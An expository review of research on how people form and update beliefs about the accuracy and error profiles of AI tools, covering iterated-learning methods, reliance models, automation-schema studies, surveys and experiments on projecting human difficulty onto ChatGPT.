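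Suppose everyone in a chain starts out believing there is a 75% chance that a tool's error rate is 5% and a 25% chance that it is 20%. The first person sees the tool make an error, which lowers their probability for the 5% rate to 43%. If people sample their answers from their posterior, this person answers "5%" with probability 43% and "20%" otherwise. A computer then simulates one answer from a tool with the chosen error rate and shows the second person whether it was right. The second person has a 73% chance of answering "5%". The third has a chance of almost exactly 75%, which is the prior, so the error that began the chain has almost no influence by then.

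The chain stays at the prior once it gets there. If one person's estimate $h'$ follows the prior, the data $d$ that it generates appear exactly as often as the next person would expect. That person's estimate $h$ then has the probability

$$\sum_d p(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h') = \sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h)$$

which is the prior again. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain will reach this state from any starting point under mild conditions, mainly that it can get from any hypothesis to any other. Each person applies the prior afresh, whereas the starting data enter only once.

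The result changes if people report the most probable value. In the same example, everyone who sees a correct answer says "5%" and everyone who sees an error says "20%". The chain leaves the 5% rate with probability 0.05 and returns to it with probability 0.80, so it spends 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of its time there. A researcher who assumed sampling would conclude that people give the 5% rate a probability of 94%, when they give it 75%. Any prior between about 46% and 80% would lead to the same reports, and so to the same 94%. Griffiths and Kalish found the same insensitivity to the prior in an example with two languages.

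Reporting an average distorts the inferred prior less. If Ruth saw a record of ten answers in each round and reported the mean of her posterior, her estimates would centre on the right level, 80%, but vary too little. A researcher who treated them as samples would estimate the strength of her prior at 30 instead of 10.

*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) tested whether people sample. Its 35 participants made predictions over 20 rounds for each of eight everyday quantities, all from the students' questionnaire. After each prediction, the computer chose the part shown in the next round at random between zero and the total the person had just predicted. Within one to four rounds, the answers no longer depended on the starting value. They settled into distributions that mostly resembled the true ones, though the spread was wrong for some quantities, including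 pharaohs' reigns.

Because each chain stayed within one person, the experiment could also test the two-examples theory. Someone who relies on two fixed memories should soon give the same answer every time, but most participants' predictions kept increasing with the partial value they were shown. For film takings, this was true of 34 of the 35 participants. The results do not rule out the possibility that people remember many examples and recall a few different ones each time.

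### Inferring hidden reliance on AI advice

Researchers studying AI advice also have to infer whether people followed it, because someone who sees a question together with the AI's answer and then gives that answer may have reached it alone. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) model what people would have answered without help, and use this to estimate how often they switched to the AI's answer.

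The model starts from questions that people answer unaided. It uses item response theory, which explains success by a person's ability $a$ and a question's difficulty $d$:

$$\log \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = s\,a - d$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's chance of being right alone, and $s$ is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. The model also predicts, with some noise, whether the person's confidence will be low, medium or high. When the AI gives advice, the model assumes that people privately form an answer with the same chance of being right, keep it if the AI agrees, and otherwise switch with probability $r$. If the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is

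$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,r$$

Suppose someone would label 60% of a set of pictures correctly alone, and labels 80% correctly when the AI recommends the correct label. Then $r$ is 0.20/0.40, or 50%, so they took the advice on half of the pictures they would otherwise have got wrong. The model estimates a separate $r$ for each combination of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI system.

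Tejeda and colleagues had 60 people sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck, with AI advice on three quarters of them. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers. One was less accurate than the average person, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Participants weren't told how accurate their classifier was, but they saw the right answer after every picture. In a second experiment, 75 people answered both before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers could observe directly when people changed their answers.

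The model inferred the same pattern of switching in the first experiment as was observed in the second. People took advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had a better classifier. With advice from the three classifiers, they got 57%, 62% and 68% of the pictures right in the first experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the second. They also used the advice well, with an average switching policy that ranked at the 97th, 87th and 92nd percentiles of all the policies they could have followed.

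However, the model measures reliance without identifying the beliefs behind it. After people have seen dozens of pictures and received feedback, $r$ reflects both what they expected at the start and what they have learned. Tejeda and colleagues leave the effect of prior beliefs about AI accuracy to future research. *Mix and Match*, a later framework, infers distinct types of decision-maker from a limited number of choices, but these types are also defined by patterns of reliance rather than by beliefs.

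### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose two people both take an AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own falls below 70%. The first thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The second thinks it is right 85% of the time but wants a 15-point advantage before giving up their own answer. They make identical choices, although the first expects twice as many errors from the AI as the second.

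Any method that infers beliefs from behaviour has to separate the prior, the likelihood and the decision rule, because behaviour depends on all three. *Who is More Bayesian* shows that when people choose between two options without random noise, a continuum of non-Bayesian beliefs can produce exactly the same choices as Bayes' rule. Noise makes the beliefs recoverable in principle, provided the experiment includes extreme priors. In practice, a Bayesian who chooses erratically can be hard to distinguish from a consistent chooser who doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

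Inferring a prior from predictions depends just as much on what we assume people report, such as the median or the mean of their posterior. The students predicted that the total time on hold would be about 1.33 times the wait so far. If they reported the median, this implies a power-law prior with $\gamma = 2.43$. If they reported the mean, the multiple is $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, which implies $\gamma \approx 4$. Among calls that keep someone waiting for at least a minute, nearly 4% last ten minutes or more under the first prior, compared with about 0.1% under the second. In a study of machine errors, a similar mistake could lead researchers to miss people's fear of rare disasters or to infer a fear they don't have.

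The prior can also be confused with the weight that people give to evidence. Suppose a second person's prior amounts to 4 right answers and 1 wrong one, half of Ruth's record, and this person counts each new answer as half an observation. Both people will expect the same accuracy after any sequence of right and wrong answers, such as 73% after one error and 40% after ten errors in a row. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) documents a similar case in perception, where behaviour reveals the ratio of prior uncertainty to sensory noise but neither quantity alone. Asking both people for the quartiles of their prior might help. Ruth should answer about 73% and 89%, and the second person about 71% and 93%, though ordinary rounding could hide a difference that small.

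*Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reports a more optimistic result. It finds that the prior, the likelihood and the penalties people attach to mistakes can in principle be recovered under broad conditions, but that reliable recovery often requires data from several levels of noise. In a study of machine errors, the nearest equivalent might be to have participants learn of errors from checkers of differing known reliability.

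Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) point out in *PriorProbe* that iterated learning also assumes participants share the researcher's likelihood, meaning the researcher's account of how each estimate generates data. If the computer simulates independent errors but a participant thinks errors come in runs, the chain may settle on something other than that person's prior. Yan and colleagues address this by alternating two kinds of choice. In their experiment, people saw the name of an emotion and picked which of two faces showed it better, then saw the chosen face and picked which of two emotions suited it better. This recovers both a person's prior over emotions and their idea of what each emotion looks like. Adding the recovered priors to a neural network improved its predictions of how individuals would read ambiguous faces. The method still assumes probability matching, so it does not solve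 the problem of the decision rule.

Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that the prior and the response process are "unidentifiable" from judgements alone. They base their argument that people sample from the correct prior on how well participants' answers matched the true distributions. A study of machine errors can't rely on such a match, because people's expectations may be wrong and the study's purpose is to find out how.

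### A chain experiment on machine errors

The chain experiments by Sanborn and Griffiths, Lewandowsky and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues dealt with fish, animal shapes, everyday quantities and faces. It is unclear whether anyone has used a chain to study what people expect of machine errors. The following design is an illustration.

The researcher names a tool and a task, such as finding legal precedents. The participant sees two reports on 100 of the tool's citations, one with 5 invented cases and one with 20, and clicks on the one that seems more likely to be the tool's. The computer keeps that report and pairs it with another that has a few more or fewer invented cases. Three of these chains of choices might start at 1, 30 and 80 invented cases. At the length that Sanborn and Griffiths used, this would take about 240 clicks. The average number of invented cases in the chosen reports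 gives the level of the person's prior, and the spread gives its strength.

A researcher could measure the links people assume between tasks by including two accuracy scores in each report, one for grammar and one for planning travel. Someone who thinks the two skills go together will mostly choose reports in which both scores are high or both are low. The researcher can then calculate the correlation that person expects from their choices, without asking about it. Sanborn and Griffiths ran chains on stick-figure animals with nine adjustable features, so two scores should be manageable.

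To measure an error profile, researchers could use the tasks themselves as the options. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to separate items such as words and images, and tasks are also separate items. Participants would read that the tool made an error on one of two tasks that it does equally often, and would say which task they think it was. Someone who expects errors on 35% of citations and 5% of summaries should pick citations 88% of the time, but so should someone who expects errors on 7% of citations and 1% of summaries. The chain would therefore show the relative error rates people expect across tasks, and researchers would need another question to find out how many errors they expect.

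The decision rule needs its own test. As with the fish, participants could first learn about fictional tools whose error rates follow a known distribution, then make choices about them. Comparing the distribution recovered from those choices with the taught one would show how consistently each person chooses, and the researcher could use this to correct the results for the real tool. The correction would fail if people choose differently when they care about the answer, as someone with strong opinions about a real chatbot might. Reading hundreds of hypothetical error reports might also change the expectations the experiment is meant to measure, so it would be sensible to ask for a simple accuracy rating before the first choice and again after the last.

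## How accurate people assume machines to be

Psychologists have suspected for more than twenty years that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task and could use automated or human aids. The students said they favoured the automated aids, but during the task they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. To explain the discrepancy, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a general belief that machines rarely make mistakes. Someone with this belief prefers the machine at first and is then unusually put off by its mistakes.

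In a follow-up, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), students searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. They initially considered the aid reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err.

### High expectations and all-or-none thinking

High expectations alone shouldn't make people react so harshly. Suppose someone expects an aid to be right 97% of the time, with a belief strength of 10. After one error, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 88%. Ruth, the paralegal who started at 80% with the same strength, dropped to 73%. The two drops are similar, at about nine and seven points, and the first person still has the higher estimate.

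The result is very different if people think an aid either works or doesn't. Suppose someone believes that a working aid is right 99% of the time and a broken one only half the time, and thinks there is a 95% chance that this one works. The expected accuracy is again 97%. But a broken aid is fifty times as likely to make an error as a working one, so a single error lowers the chance that the aid works from 95% to 28%, and the expected accuracy falls to 63%.

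*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire with separate scales for the two beliefs, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes all-or-none thinking as the belief that automation works either perfectly or not at all. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, used imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. The two scales were weakly correlated. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, while high expectations were not significantly associated with the loss. Merritt and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema.

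This would also explain why the students who searched for soldiers were more forgiving when they knew why an aid might err. If people learn that even a working aid errs one time in ten, an error is weaker evidence that the aid is broken. In the example, the expected accuracy would start lower, at 88%, but a single error would reduce it only to 82%.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) note, however, that the questionnaire's scales have had poor internal consistency, which means that people's answers to questions about the same belief don't agree well with one another. Random error of this kind makes measured correlations weaker than the true ones. If it accounted for 40% of the variation in each scale, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would show up as 0.3. The weak correlation between the two scales may therefore understate how often the beliefs go together, and poor measurement may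 partly explain the missing link between high expectations and lost trust. Gibson and colleagues wrote a more consistent questionnaire, but it predicted people's views of a system's trustworthiness and their intentions to rely on it about as well as the old one did.

More recent experiments cast doubt on whether people expect machines to be so accurate. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave people a simulated medical X-ray task and told them that the advice they received came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People thought the expert more reliable than the AI, and the AI more reliable than the novice, so whether people expect more of a machine than of a person evidently depends on the person's expertise. They also forgave the AI's failures as readily as those of either human.

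*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022) reports a similar result for loan decisions. On a 100-point scale, people's trust averaged 85 for human support, 78 for a decision-support system and 76 for an AI, even though they judged all three about equally reliable. Those who had seen only correct recommendations estimated reliability at about 86%, and those who had also seen a failure estimated it at about 83%.

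The experimenters treat the first figure as an underestimate because the support had been right every time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) also says that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because the schema leads them to give errors too much weight. But an estimate below the observed record isn't necessarily a mistake. Ruth, whose prior amounts to 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, should expect 87% accuracy after five correct recommendations in a row. Anyone who calls her estimate too low would have to show that her prior was unreasonable or that she had seen enough recommendations to outweigh it.

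### Expected, actual and acceptable errors

Few studies have asked a representative sample of a population to estimate error rates. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction*, did so with 3,086 people in a German household survey. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and say how many the credit agency Schufa would mistakenly assess as solvent. They also asked about the reverse error, in which solvent people are assessed as insolvent, and how many mistakes of each kind would be acceptable. Respondents then answered similar questions about predictions of reoffending, suitability for a job and healthy behaviour. Half were told that a computer program made these predictions, and half that human experts did.

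The respondents expected algorithms to be wrong about a quarter of the time, and only a few expected perfection. The error rates they expected from algorithms and from experts did not differ overall. They thought algorithms would overlook about five fewer suitable applicants per hundred than experts, but would make one or two more errors per hundred in judging healthy behaviour. If a perfect automation schema is a belief about how accurate machines are, hardly anyone in this sample held it.

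Comparing these estimates with the truth takes some work, because the published accuracy figures are not error rates. They are AUCs, short for "area under the curve". In credit scoring, the AUC is the chance that the algorithm assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaults than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rebitschek and colleagues converted each respondent's two error rates into an AUC by drawing the curve as two straight lines. If $m$ is the share of defaulters whom the algorithm misses and $f$ is the share of reliable payers whom it wrongly flags, the area works out as

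$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{m+f}{2}$$

For credit scoring, the respondents' average estimate was 0.80, very close to Schufa's own figure of 0.81, but about 46% of them were clearly too optimistic and 33% clearly too pessimistic. For COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, the average estimate was 0.75, the actual figure was 0.68, and 61% of respondents were too optimistic. On these figures, the claim in the paper's title holds for most people only in the case of reoffending.

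The straight lines probably understate the algorithms' error rates, though. An algorithm that produces a risk score has a curve that bulges above them, because the AUC takes in every possible cut-off, whereas a lender has to pick one. If we assume that the scores of defaulters and reliable payers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 corresponds to error rates of about 27%, and an AUC of 0.68 to about 37%, at the cut-off where both kinds of error are equally common. The respondents' averages imply error rates of 20% and 25%, so by this reckoning they underestimated the errors of both algorithms. Rebitschek and colleagues add that Schufa reported its own accuracy, and that the records used to test COMPAS leave out people who reoffend without being caught.

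The error rates people would accept, 5% to 7%, were far lower than the rates they expected. Even these rates allow more mistakes than they seem to, because only about 21 in every 1,000 borrowers default. At the average error rates the respondents accepted, an algorithm would catch 20 of those 21 but also flag 58 of the 979 reliable payers, so nearly three quarters of the people it flagged would be reliable payers. An error rate of 6% could also describe very different algorithms, depending on whether it means 6% of reliable payers, 6% of all borrowers or 6% of the algorithm's warnings.

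Expectations also varied with people's circumstances. People who were too pessimistic about credit scoring had less education, about €500 a month less household income, and more unemployment in the past ten years. Those who were too optimistic were more likely to have finished college than those whose expectations were about right. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that educated people may have seen more exaggerated claims about AI, and that some of the pessimism may reflect partly justified distrust among people whom such systems could harm.

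### What surveys say about chatbots

Recent surveys about chatbots mostly ask for words or ratings instead of percentages. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, conducted for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, in which 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A majority also thought it at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes things up, contradicts experts, makes typing or grammatical errors, and fails to follow instructions. Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults about how often they could trust AI to provide correct information. 9% said always or just about always, 29% most of the time, 51% "some of the time", and 12% none of the time.

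Such answers are hard to turn into a level of accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on 150 questions a day about emerging news for 14 days. Average accuracy was 88%, though the best systems did much better. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong about once in 22 questions, and GPT-5 about once in 7. A person could fairly say that either "sometimes" makes mistakes, although GPT-5 was wrong three times as often. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong half the time might use the same word.

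Questions about trust add another complication because the answers depend heavily on people's attitudes to AI. In the Google survey, only 11% of people called AI's results "very trustworthy". People who thought AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with people who didn't think it useful. Being very familiar with AI multiplied the odds by only 2.3. Kelley and colleagues also cite research in which people tended towards either low or high trust in generative AI. This resembles all-or-none thinking, but it might only show that the population contains both enthusiasts and sceptics.

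Asking people how often they notice errors also doesn't show how accurate they assume machines to be. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding on a daily basis* found that 23% of Britons who use AI to find facts said they encounter false or invented answers very or fairly often, compared with 33% of daily users. Daily users may see more errors because they ask more questions, even if the error rate is the same. A person who asks 50 questions a week of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will get two or three wrong answers a week, while someone who asks it five questions a month will get one about every four months. Neither will notice errors in answers they don't check.

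The daily users in YouGov's survey were also more trusting. Of these, 43% rated chatbots at least 6 out of 10 as a source of facts, compared with 14% of all Britons. Experience may have raised their expectations, or people with low expectations may have stopped using chatbots. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Perceived ability and perceived difficulty

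Item response theory can describe what people expect more exactly than a survey rating. Tejeda and colleagues used it to model people's own chances of being right, and Markelle Kelly and colleagues, in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, use it to model what people believe about others. Suppose $a$ is the ability that a person attributes to someone or something else, and $d$ is how difficult the person thinks a question is for them. The chance $p$ that the person gives to a correct answer then follows from

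$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a - d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

When ability and difficulty are equal, $p$ is 50%. Only the gap between them matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

Participants in Kelly's team's trivia experiment estimated scores out of 12 instead of stating probabilities. The model therefore adds random noise to $p$ and divides the range from 0 to 1 into 13 equal bins, one for each score from 0 to 12. Without noise, a probability of 63% falls into the bin for a score of 8.

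The same equation describes the scores people actually get, the scores they think they got, and the scores they think the other got, each with its own abilities and difficulties. In the simplest version, people credit the other with a single ability across all subjects. In a fuller version, they credit it with a separate ability for each subject, and the model estimates the correlations between these abilities. The abilities and difficulties together give the level and the error profile, and the correlations are meant to capture the links people assume between tasks.

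The team also compared three ways in which people might connect their view of the other with their view of themselves:

- They use the same abilities and difficulties for both, so they expect the other to do as well as they think they did.
- They assume that the questions are equally hard for both, but add an amount $\delta$ to their own perceived ability to get the other's.
- They judge the other's abilities and difficulties independently of their own.

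The case with $\delta$ is the easiest to work through. When the others were high scorers, the estimates of $\delta$ for questions about cities were 0.79 for another person and 1.72 for an AI. Take someone whose perceived ability at cities exceeds the perceived difficulty by 0.54. This person sees a 63% chance of answering correctly. For another person the gap is 0.54 + 0.79 = 1.33, which gives 79%, and for the AI it is 0.54 + 1.72 = 2.26, which gives 91%. Now suppose the next questions are harder, with a difficulty one unit higher for everyone:

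| | Self | Another person | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of questions | 63% | 79% | 91% |
| Harder set | 39% | 58% | 78% |

The person's expectation falls by 24 points for themselves but by only 13 for the AI, although the difficulty rose equally for both, because the curve flattens as $p$ approaches 100%. People who think highly of a machine can therefore seem to expect similar accuracy on easy and hard questions, even if they believe that hard questions are harder for the machine, just as they are for themselves.

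### The trivia experiment

Markelle Kelly and colleagues recruited 203 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in January 2023. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice questions, four on each of art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, they estimated their own score and the score of either "an AI system" or another participant. Two thirds then saw both true scores. The rest got no feedback, so their estimates show what people expect of an AI or a stranger before seeing any results.

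Without feedback, people expected the AI to score an average of 3.0 points (25 percentage points) higher than themselves on 12 questions, and another person to score 0.8 points (7 percentage points) higher. These gaps are relative to people's estimates of their own scores, so they don't show how accurate people expect the AI or the other person to be. Someone who guesses 5 for themselves and 8 for the AI has the same 3-point gap as someone who guesses 8 and 11, but expects the AI to make four times as many errors.

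The size of the gap also depended on how well people thought they had done. When they thought they had done badly, they lowered their estimates for other people, but their estimates for the AI hardly changed. This fits the worked example, in which a set that reduces the person's own chances reduces the AI's much less. When people thought they had done very well, they put others slightly below themselves. Psychologists had already found that people tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones.

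Feedback narrowed the gap between AI and human ratings but did not close it. People adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end they still rated high-scoring AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and low-scoring AIs about 0.2 points above. These gaps can be used to estimate the strength of people's priors. The gap was about 2.2 points without feedback, and by the last set people had seen the results of 180 questions. If the priors about AIs and people both have strength $n$, and people update by Bayes' rule, the gap should shrink to $n/(n+180)$ of its original size. A remaining gap of 0.6 implies a strength of nearly 70, and 0.2 implies about 18. Both are stronger than Ruth's prior, which had a strength of 10. These estimates are rough because the original gap comes from a different group of participants.

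People were even slower to revise their estimates of their own scores. The low-scoring AIs and humans scored about 3 points below the average participant. After seeing 15 sets of true scores, participants still expected to do about as well as these low scorers.

#### Which beliefs about the self carry over

The researchers compared the three connections between self and other by fitting each to a participant's earlier estimates and using it to predict the next round. The table converts their published results into the typical probability each version gave to the score the participant then named. Random guessing among the 13 possible scores would give 7.7%.

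| | Person, no feedback | AI, no feedback | Person, with feedback | AI, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as self | 6.9% | 0.3% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Same difficulties, different ability | 15.1% | 17.9% | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Independent of self | 12.6% | 17.0% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

People clearly don't assume an AI will score the same as they think they did. With feedback, the model that treats the AI independently predicts best, and Markelle Kelly and colleagues conclude that people rely less on their views of themselves when judging an AI than when judging another person. The results without feedback are closer to a true prior, and there the model that assumes shared difficulties does slightly better. People may therefore start by assuming that the same questions are hard for an AI as for them but that it is much more capable, then judge it separately from themselves as they see its scores.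 However, the differences between the models are small for AI, and each no-feedback group had only about 34 people. Experiments that directly vary the difficulty of the task give better evidence on whether people expect the same tasks to be hard for machines and humans.

#### Assumed links between subjects

Participants who received feedback distinguished between subjects. For both AIs and people, a model with a separate ability for each subject predicted participants' last four estimates better than a model with one ability. But participants perceived abilities as much more strongly correlated in AIs than in people, when the true correlations were similar. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias.

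A correlation between ratings doesn't prove that people think the abilities are linked. The model calculates the correlation across participants, so it is high whenever people who rate an AI highly at art also rate it highly at cities. That could happen because some people are optimistic about AI in every subject and others are pessimistic, even if none of them would treat success at art as evidence that the AI will do well at cities.

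The way estimates changed over time is more convincing. At first, people expected the AI to do about equally well on art, video games and cities. After one round of feedback on the low-scoring AIs, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four subjects. Yet they had initially underestimated these AIs at mathematics and video games, so the results in those two subjects should have raised their estimates. Disappointing results in the other subjects apparently outweighed this evidence. Even in the last round, their estimates for the four subjects were too close together, given that the low-scoring AIs got 63% of the mathematics questions right and only 29% of the art questions. A user with these expectations would check too many mathematics answers and too few art history answers.

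It is less clear that assuming such links was a mistake, because no single AI produced the scores people saw. The researchers ran six versions of two language-model systems, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, and for each subject picked the version whose accuracy came closest to that of real participants. The high-scoring "AI system" used a different version for each subject, and the low-scoring one combined three versions. A participant who thought one system was answering everything had good reason to treat its art scores as evidence about its knowledge of cities. But scores combined from different versions could have been less closely linked across subjects than any single system's scores would be.

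The matching let the researchers compare AI and human ratings fairly, since a high-scoring AI got 70.8% of the cities questions right and the matching people got 71.3%. But we can't learn from the experiment whether people overestimate AI in general, because the researchers chose how accurate the AI would be. They also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task, and only Mechanical Turk workers, who may not know much about trivia or AI. Using trivia probably raised people's expectations of the AI, since earlier research found that people expect AI to do better than humans at objective tasks such as retrieving facts. The same workers might have expected much less of an AI that gave advice about a family quarrel.

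The participants also gave their answers in January 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about two months, so many of them must have had little experience of chatbots. The AIs they judged were much weaker than today's. In most subjects, someone who expected an AI to get 11 out of 12 trivia questions right was overestimating even the high-scoring AIs. The same guess would probably be about right for a leading chatbot in 2026.

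## Expecting machines to fail where people fail

The trivia experiment suggested that people initially assume that questions they find hard are also hard for an AI. This is human projection, the assumption that whatever predicts human success also predicts machine success. Such inferences usually work for people. For example, an accountant who can't add 7 and 5 is bad at the job. But a chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", as ChatGPT once did, may still be good at accounting.

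### What an easy mistake reveals

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) models how people learn from a machine's results when they assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for the machine. In the model, as in item response theory, the chance of success rises with the machine's overall ability and falls with the difficulty of the task.

Suppose a machine is either strong or weak, and both seem equally likely at first. A strong machine succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak one succeeds on 80% and 20%. If the machine fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong drops to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or 9%. If it fails a hard task, the chance drops only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.80), or 33%. The table also gives the accuracy we should then expect on each type of task.

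| Result seen | Chance that the machine is strong | Expected accuracy on easy tasks | Expected accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 89% | 40% |
| Easy failure | 9% | 82% | 24% |
| Hard failure | 33% | 86% | 33% |
| Easy success | 55% | 90% | 42% |
| Hard success | 75% | 94% | 50% |

Both machines usually pass easy tasks, so we learn much more from a failure on one than from a pass. On hard tasks, we learn more from a success.

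This pattern depends on how ability and difficulty combine. In the example, a strong machine is a tenth as likely as a weak one to fail an easy task, and half as likely to fail a hard one. Easy failures are more damaging whenever this ratio rises with difficulty, as it does on the usual item response curves. (The February 2025 version of the paper prints the inequality for failures the wrong way round, which would make hard failures the more damaging. Its predictions need the ratio to rise.)

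Projection enters through the difficulty that people have in mind. If $d_H$ is a task's difficulty for humans and $d_A$ its difficulty for the AI, people act as if the AI faced a difficulty of

$$\tilde d_A = \lambda\, d_H + (1-\lambda)\, d_A$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). Dreyfuss and Raux derive this from a person who first guesses that a task is as hard for the AI as for people, then gets a vague impression of how hard it really is for the AI. The vaguer the impression, the more the person should stick to the initial guess. Projection can therefore be a sensible response to knowing very little about a machine.

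Expecting machines to fail where people fail is misleading when a machine's errors are unrelated to how hard people find the task. Suppose a strong machine is right 90% of the time on every task, a weak one is right 50% of the time, and a given machine is equally likely to be either. Any failure should then lower the chance that it is strong from 50% to 17%. Someone who used the table instead would lower that chance too much after a failure on an easy task and too little after a failure on a hard one.

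### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To find out whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those nearly everyone solved.

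Other participants solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had solved each one. On average, they expected 64% accuracy from the person and 80% from ChatGPT. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, expected accuracy was about 6.5 points lower for the person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual accuracy was only about 1 point lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants therefore overestimated ChatGPT's accuracy on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

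The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because people only partly project human difficulty onto it, or because they project it fully but think ChatGPT is very good at mathematics, which would also flatten the slope. To separate these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' slope was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT, which favours the second explanation. However, this group would also include anyone who answered close to 100% regardless of the problem.

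Belief projection could also have added to the slope. Participants had just solved each problem themselves, and some may have assumed that ChatGPT would give the same answer. They would have been most confident in their answers on the easy problems.

The experiment then tested how people react to a single result. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a very hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated again. As the model predicts, a success raised their estimates more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy. The published slopes imply a difference between hard and easy problems of about 13 points for successes but only about 5 for failures. For predictions about a person, the differences were about 16 and 11 points.

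The most common claim about projection, that silly mistakes ruin a machine's reputation, has the weakest evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people also generalise directly between problems of similar difficulty. Participants were predicting performance on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant. Participant selection may also have affected the result. People who saw ChatGPT fail were more likely to get a comprehension question wrong, and the researchers replaced those who did. If some of them answered wrongly because they couldn't believe that ChatGPT had failed an easy problem, the people who found the failure most surprising are missing from the data.

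### Why projection leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux show that more experience with an AI may not correct the errors people make when they judge it from a single result. In their delegation experiment, people could solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI could solve 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. In their model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI never settles on this policy.

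To see why, suppose that person first gives the AI only the hard problems. It solves 66% of them, far more than people do, so the person infers that it has much greater ability. On an item response curve fitted to the human results, anyone who solves 66% of the hard problems should solve 96% of the easy ones, so the person gives the AI the easy problems too. The AI then solves 66% of both kinds, which no single level of ability can explain. The level that fits best predicts that it solves about 90% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's, so the person keeps using the AI for everything.

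Economists call this kind of resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The person's choice is the best one given their belief, and their belief is the closest that their mistaken model can get to the results they see. Never using the AI is also an equilibrium, because the person then sees no results that could change their mind. Using it for only one kind of problem is not, because the person would take success there as a reason to use it for both kinds and failure as a reason to use it for neither.

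The same reasoning affects when people adopt an improving technology. An AI that is equally good at both kinds of problem and gets steadily better should take over the hard problems once it can solve more than 23% of them, and the easy ones once it can solve more than 78%. On the item response curve, full adoption becomes stable when the AI's two success rates add up to more than people's, which here means more than 101%. Someone who fully projects would not keep using the AI until it could solve about 51% of each kind, and might then give it every problem, which would be too late for the hard ones and too early for the easy ones.

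In the experiment, participants delegated 60 problems one at a time and saw each result. They then chose who would solve a final batch of ten easy and ten hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux tried to vary how much people projected by changing how they presented the AI. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers, and the other with a "black box" that had no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

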